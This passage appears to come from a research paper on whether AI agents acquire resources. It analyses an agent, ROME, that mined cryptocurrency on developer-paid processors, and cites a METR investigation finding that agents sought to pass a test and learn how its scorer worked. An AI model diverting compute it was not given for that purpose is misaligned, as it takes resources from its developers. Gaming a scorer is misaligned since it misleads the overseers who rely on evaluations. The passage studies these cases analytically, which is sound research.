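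Imitation is a plausible alternative explanation for ROME's cryptocurrency mining. Its training data included code from about a million public repositories and records of people administering computer systems, and mining software is easy to find online. An agent that tries many commands during reinforcement learning might run such software without any plan for the money. It seems less likely that ROME was exploiting the scoring rule, because there is no evidence in the report that mining improved its scores.

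If the agent had a goal that the money could serve, the case would fit the regional model quite closely. The developers paid for the processors, so using them for mining may have taken nothing from anything the agent valued. Under Theorem 1, the agent would then be free to divert them, and under Theorem 2, it would have to take something if it could not do as well by other means. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a way to spend what it earned and checking whether it mined less when the money no longer helped.

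A more recent case involved OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents appeared to be seeking a passing score on a test and an understanding of how the scorer worked. The case is therefore better evidence of agents exploiting a scoring rule than of a general drive to acquire resources.
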